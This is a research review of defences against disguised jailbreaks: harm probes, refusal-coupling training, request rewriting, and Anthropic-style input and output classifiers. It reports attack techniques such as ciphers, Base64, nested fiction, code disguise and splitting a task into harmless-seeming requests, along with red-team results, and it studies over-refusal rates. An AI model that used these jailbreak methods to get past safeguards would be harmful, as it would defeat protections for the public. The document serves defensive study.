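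The most informative test comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on plain text to recognize dangerous chemical and biological content in conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on conversations encoded with five ciphers. One cipher swaps neighbouring letters, making it the closest of the five to scrambled spelling. They measured how often the probe scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%.

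The figure was about 60% on ciphers that the model could not read. After the researchers trained the model to read them, it rose to as much as 98.85% with the same probe, close to the 99.90% for plain text. The probe is unlikely to have been simply detecting a cipher, because the figure was low before this training. Once a model can decode a text, it seems to register the harm in much the same form as in plain language.

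This supports the view that a model can register harm in an encoded request and answer anyway, but it does not show when the model registers the harm. The probe's input was whole conversations, including the answers, so it may have detected harm that appeared only as the model wrote. The model had also been specially trained in each cipher, whereas large models learn Base64 during pretraining.

He and colleagues also found that probes on the residual stream were the least informative. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention or feed-forward blocks did better, in some cases by more than ten points on a measure that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. The model may therefore still have information about the harm when the signal in the residual stream is weak, as it is for requests disguised as code.

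### Training harm and refusal to activate together

When a model registers harm without refusing, strengthening the harm signal whenever it runs can restore refusals, but *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found this too indiscriminate. The best setting restored refusals to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. Chua and colleagues instead trained the model to connect the harm and refusal signals. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), rewards the model for activating both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones.

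For a harmful request, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and the target m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, mostly because p_ref is low. The penalty disappears once both values reach the target. For a harmless request, any positive value adds a penalty. The same rule applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch harm that appears only there. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The training adjusts a set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model's size.

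Chua and colleagues report that HARC reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Their "attack success rate" is an average harm rating, rescaled from a five-point scale so that 0 is the safest and 1 the most harmful. Llama's score of 0.430 before HARC could mean that 43% of replies were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every reply was moderately harmful.

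| Jailbreak | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Disguise as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The average combines very different results. Without the code disguise, the score fell by a factor of about 17 in Llama and 11 in Qwen, but with it the score fell by less than a fifth in either model. HARC strengthens signals that the model already produces, and requests disguised as code produced almost none in the prompt. The method might therefore do little against encoded requests whose harm the model registers only once it starts to answer. Chua and colleagues did not test Base64, ciphers or scrambled text, and the four jailbreaks in this test did not include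 the persona framing from their analysis.

Connecting the two directions produced only part of the improvement. On three of the jailbreaks, training with just the two further terms lowered Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the connection lowered it to 0.120. So ordinary refusal training that protected harmless answers accounted for about 70% of the reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen. Training on both the prompt and the reply was no safer overall than training on one of them, but its main benefit was that the models refused fewer harmless requests.

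The side effects were small in the two main models. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas plain refusal training raised it to 23.9%. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions hardly changed on average. HARC also lowered the harm scores of the larger versions, but they refused more harmless requests. In one test set, the share of harmless requests that Qwen-2.5-72B refused rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

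Anyone with access to the model's weights can also remove HARC's protection by training the model on only about 160 harmful examples, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. HARC probably takes fewer because it changes so little of the model. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against jailbreaks designed to defeat it.

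## Decoding or rewriting a request before judging it

Surface filters miss reworded requests, and a developer cannot list every disguise in advance. The developer can instead have the request's meaning recovered before it is judged. A separate model can restate the request in plain English, or the main model can work out what the user wants before answering. A developer can also leave the request as it is and check the answer, which is often in plain text even when the request was not.

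### Same meaning, different structure

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define what such a defence should achieve. They start with a linking, which pairs each request in one set with a request in another. It might pair "Where is Paris located?" with the same question in Base64. The linking is structural if both requests in every pair have the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A system is safe under the linking if, for every pair (x, y),

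safe reply to x ⇒ safe reply to y

The problem is narrower than mismatched generalization because it excludes requests with unfamiliar content, as well as role play and persuasion that change what the prompt means.

Two requests count as having the same meaning if a model represents them with similar vectors, or if a clearly specified transformation turns one into the other and reasonably preserves the meaning. Base64 encoding easily meets the second condition because anyone can reverse it exactly. Changing a request's grammatical form is harder to judge because it can alter what the user is asking for.

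The definition applies to each pair separately, so similar average success rates don't show that it is met. When Broomfield and colleagues split text requests over several messages, the average success rate across models rose only from 21.0% to 24.1%. But 41.7% of the successful requests to Claude 3 Opus worked only when split, and another 8.3% worked only when sent whole.

The definition also measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that gave harmful answers to both versions of every request would satisfy it. Consistency helps only if the model handles one version well, and that version is usually plain English. Six models that Broomfield and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 1% and 10% of plain English requests.

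### Restating the request in plain English

Their safeguard uses this. A rewriting model turns the user's input into a "plain English instruction that clearly captures the core intent", and the main model answers that instruction. If the answer is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise the system discards the answer and gives the main model the original request. A poor rewrite can therefore cause a wrong decision about whether to refuse, but it does not affect the answer to a request that passes.

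Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the main one, and they used GPT-4o for both. Such a model meets the demand for safety-capability parity. The proof that fast filters must sometimes fail does not apply to it, because it is no faster than the model it protects.

The safeguard was tested on the two disguises that had worked best against GPT-4o, both of which put words into images. The comparison included NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's widely used set of safety tools, which also ran on GPT-4o.

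| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| Rewriting check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The last row shows what the check let through or blocked before GPT-4o received the original request. The check let through 14% of the harmful requests, and GPT-4o then gave no harmful answer to more than half of those. Most refusals of harmless requests also came from GPT-4o, which refused 13% of them without any safeguard. The automated scorer recorded the check as blocking 6% of harmless requests, but when the researchers read these cases, they found that most were scoring mistakes.

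Rewriting blocked about as many harmful requests as NeMo did, but far fewer harmless ones. The harmless set contained only 90 instructions, each in two disguises, so the increase from 13% to 17% is about seven replies. Broomfield and colleagues did not test the safeguard on scrambled letters, Base64 or changes of grammatical form.

There is some reason to expect rewriting to work when only the grammar of a request has changed. A rewriting model that has to produce an instruction would turn "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?" into "Explain how to bake bread." Gemma-2 2B refused harmful commands far more reliably than harmful conditionals, so rewriting could remove much of that gap in refusals without retraining the model on varied safety data.

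But Gemma also refused borderline harmless requests about three times as often when they were phrased as commands rather than conditionals, so the same step could make needless refusals more common. A restatement can also lose meaning, as when "How did people bake bread in ancient Rome?" becomes "Explain how to bake bread" and is no longer a question about history. In the same way, a student's question about a historical weapon could become a request for instructions, which the model would refuse.

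### Decoding errors and the cost of rewriting

A rewriting model can only restate what it understands. Broomfield and colleagues found that the models properly understood 44.8% of instructions written in Welsh or Tamil, and only 2.8% when the text was in an image. If the same model both rewrites and answers requests, it usually cannot give a useful answer to a request it cannot restate.

The two readings of a request can still differ, because models choose their words partly at random. If a rewriting model misread a question about guns as one about fonts, as one model did in the 2023 experiments, the main model would answer the question about fonts, and the system would classify the request as safe. The system would then send the original request to the main model, which might decode it correctly.

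An ordinary program can avoid such errors for standard codes such as Base64 and ROT13, because it can reverse them exactly with very little computation. Any judge that reads English can then assess the result. This does not help with a cipher a user has invented, or with the thousands of symbol sets that Erziev found some models could partly read.

Rewriting adds computation and delay because the system writes three texts for each harmless request: the restatement, an answer it discards, and the answer the user sees. If a restatement took 30 tokens and an answer 500 (invented numbers), the system would write 1,030 tokens instead of 500, and the user would wait about twice as long. Broomfield and colleagues note that a developer could detect the refusal from the main model's activations instead of its reply. That would probably make the discarded answer unnecessary, but it requires access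 to the model's internals.

### Working out the request before answering

A reasoning model can decode and judge a request without a second model, because it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason explicitly about whether a request is safe, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Such a model might first write out the decoded text of a Base64 request and then evaluate whether to comply. The decoded request is in ordinary wording, which refusal training covers best.

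When the harm signal appears could matter as much as how the request is worded. Chua and colleagues found that a harm signal missing from the prompt often returned while the model was writing its answer, too late to produce a refusal. If the model first writes the decoded request in its reasoning, the signal could return before the answer begins. This is a plausible explanation of why reasoning might help, but their experiments did not test it.

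Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) write in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* that recent models often recover a disguised intent and then refuse, which makes many surface disguises ineffective. This is a general observation, not a success rate. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also resisted past-tense requests better than the company's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it differed from them in ways other than reasoning.

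Latif and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3 models give unsafe answers more often, so reasoning alone does not ensure a refusal. It can help a model identify what a request is asking for, but the model still needs safety training on how to respond.

A model that resists single techniques may not resist several at once. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that an open reasoning model mostly withstood techniques used one at a time but often failed against combinations. However, they used only 70 prompts and did not combine encodings.

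Reasoning has another drawback besides using extra tokens. It helps a model decode a distorted request, so if the model fails to refuse, its answer is likely to be more useful to the attacker, as the jailbreak tax on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests.

### Checking the answer

A classifier that checks a model's output can deal with many kinds of distorted requests without recognizing the distortion. If a user asks "Wehre is Prais lcoated?" and the model answers "In northern France", the classifier can judge that answer without knowing how the user spelled the question. This also works for a reworded request, and for a Base64 request if the model replies in English.

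Anthropic's best-known defence of this kind is a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on requests and answers that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects included high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones included making restricted chemicals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a subject however it was worded.

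The output classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token t, it estimates p_t, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as p_t exceeds a threshold. The penalty in training is

L = λ · L_text − Σ [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)]

The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the sum runs over all the answer's tokens. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, and λ sets its weight. For a harmful answer, every token with a low p_t adds to the penalty, so the classifier learns to recognize harm early.

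The system cannot undo a decision to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.8 and the scores after four tokens would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The answer ends at the third token, even though the score would have fallen back below the threshold at the fourth. Long harmless answers may be stopped more often, because each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the highest score so far, rather than on each score separately, improved performance.

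### How well the classifiers held up

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a subject area. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None got more than six answered in comparable detail.

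One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had detected harm. An output check therefore depends on both the classifier's judgment and the software that stops the answer.

The early version refused far too many requests to be usable in a product. Sharma and colleagues built later classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested them on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The system refused more than 95% of these with the classifiers and 14% without them. On real traffic to Claude.ai, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about four in every thousand requests, and they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This later version had an acceptable refusal rate, but the most thorough human testing was done on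 the early one.

Anthropic has since reduced both the computing overhead and the refusals. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip for running language models, gives the company's newer figures as a computing overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and a refusal rate of 0.05% for harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The comparison with 2025 is approximate because the earlier refusal figure was an increase across all traffic, and because a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less computing to a larger model.

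### Answers in code

An output classifier can fail if the model encodes its answer, because encoded text is harder to check. This is a serious gap for Base64, since GPT-4 in the 2023 experiments answered harmful Base64 requests much more often when it also replied in Base64.

A classifier can learn a standard code, but an answer in a private code may be unreadable to anyone who has not seen the prompt that explains it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, along with requests to disguise the output so that it makes no sense without the input. The input classifier only has to detect that the user is asking for an answer the output classifier could not read, without working out what the user wants to know.

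This rule makes the two classifiers more effective together than either would be alone, but it could also block legitimate requests. A programmer may need a configuration file in Base64, and a teacher may want a coded message for a puzzle. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together would need the rule less because it would have both the key and the coded text, though it would still have to be capable enough to use the key.

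### Saving on computing

Many systems save money by using a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all the traffic and a stronger one examines only what the first flags. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a policy, relies on smaller, faster classifiers to choose what it assesses. To avoid delays, the Safety Reasoner sometimes runs separately from the conversation, and it may then detect a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

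A cascade can have the same weakness as a small input filter. If its small classifier cannot decode Base64, it may not flag a Base64 request, and the request never reaches the model that could have decoded it. Screening answers instead of requests reduces the problem. A small classifier could also use the main model's activations, like the probe that He and colleagues tested on ciphers.

When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect misuse of its models in cyberattacks. Its summary of these safeguards does not cover how they perform on encoded text.

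### Refusing legitimate text

An error rate can be low on average but high for particular users. A rate of 0.05% is one error per 2,000 harmless queries, but those errors are likely to fall mostly on people who work near a forbidden subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because too many were false alarms. The company continued to block work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

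People who use encoded text for ordinary purposes could have a similar problem. Broomfield and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in image-based disguises. They suggest that a model may learn to treat a format as a warning sign if the format is more common in its safety training than elsewhere. A system that recovers a request's meaning before judging it should make fewer of these mistakes than one that blocks anything unusual, if it decodes the text correctly.

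On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This reduces the harm from false alarms, because a user whose harmless request triggers the classifiers may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic still expects some false alarms because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

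### What developers disclose about current models

Published results for current models cover resistance to jailbreaks in general but include little about distorted wording. Anthropic's additional safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 focus on biology and cybersecurity. For other harmful requests, such as requests for hateful text, the main protection is the model's own refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that without those safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions on Claude.ai improved the results.

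Several outside groups, including Gray Swan, tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many jailbreak strategies to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic reports the results of these tests by tester and task, and gives no separate result for encoded, scrambled or reworded requests.

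Other figures are also hard to apply to distorted wording. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure its performance on other techniques. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% involved encoding or grammar. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed no system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra among its recent updates in late November 2026.

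Most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues studied, many of which used ciphers, do not get past Anthropic's current filters. This is the closest evidence on ciphers, and it is encouraging for the subjects the filters cover. It doesn't show which part of the system stopped the jailbreaks, or how many harmless encoded requests the filters would block. Developers have a reason to withhold such details, and Sharma and colleagues say they left some out of their paper to protect the system.

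Better decoding does not help when a harmful task is split into requests that each look harmless. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1, but in ten sessions its testers split a task into requests that were defensive or educational on their own, and the model answered them. Four of those sessions eventually led to a working attack on software, each with the help of a second, weaker model. The safeguards did block requests that stated the overall aim. The other requests were in plain language and contained no hidden instruction, so a system would have had to connect them to discover their purpose. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from more than one conversation.
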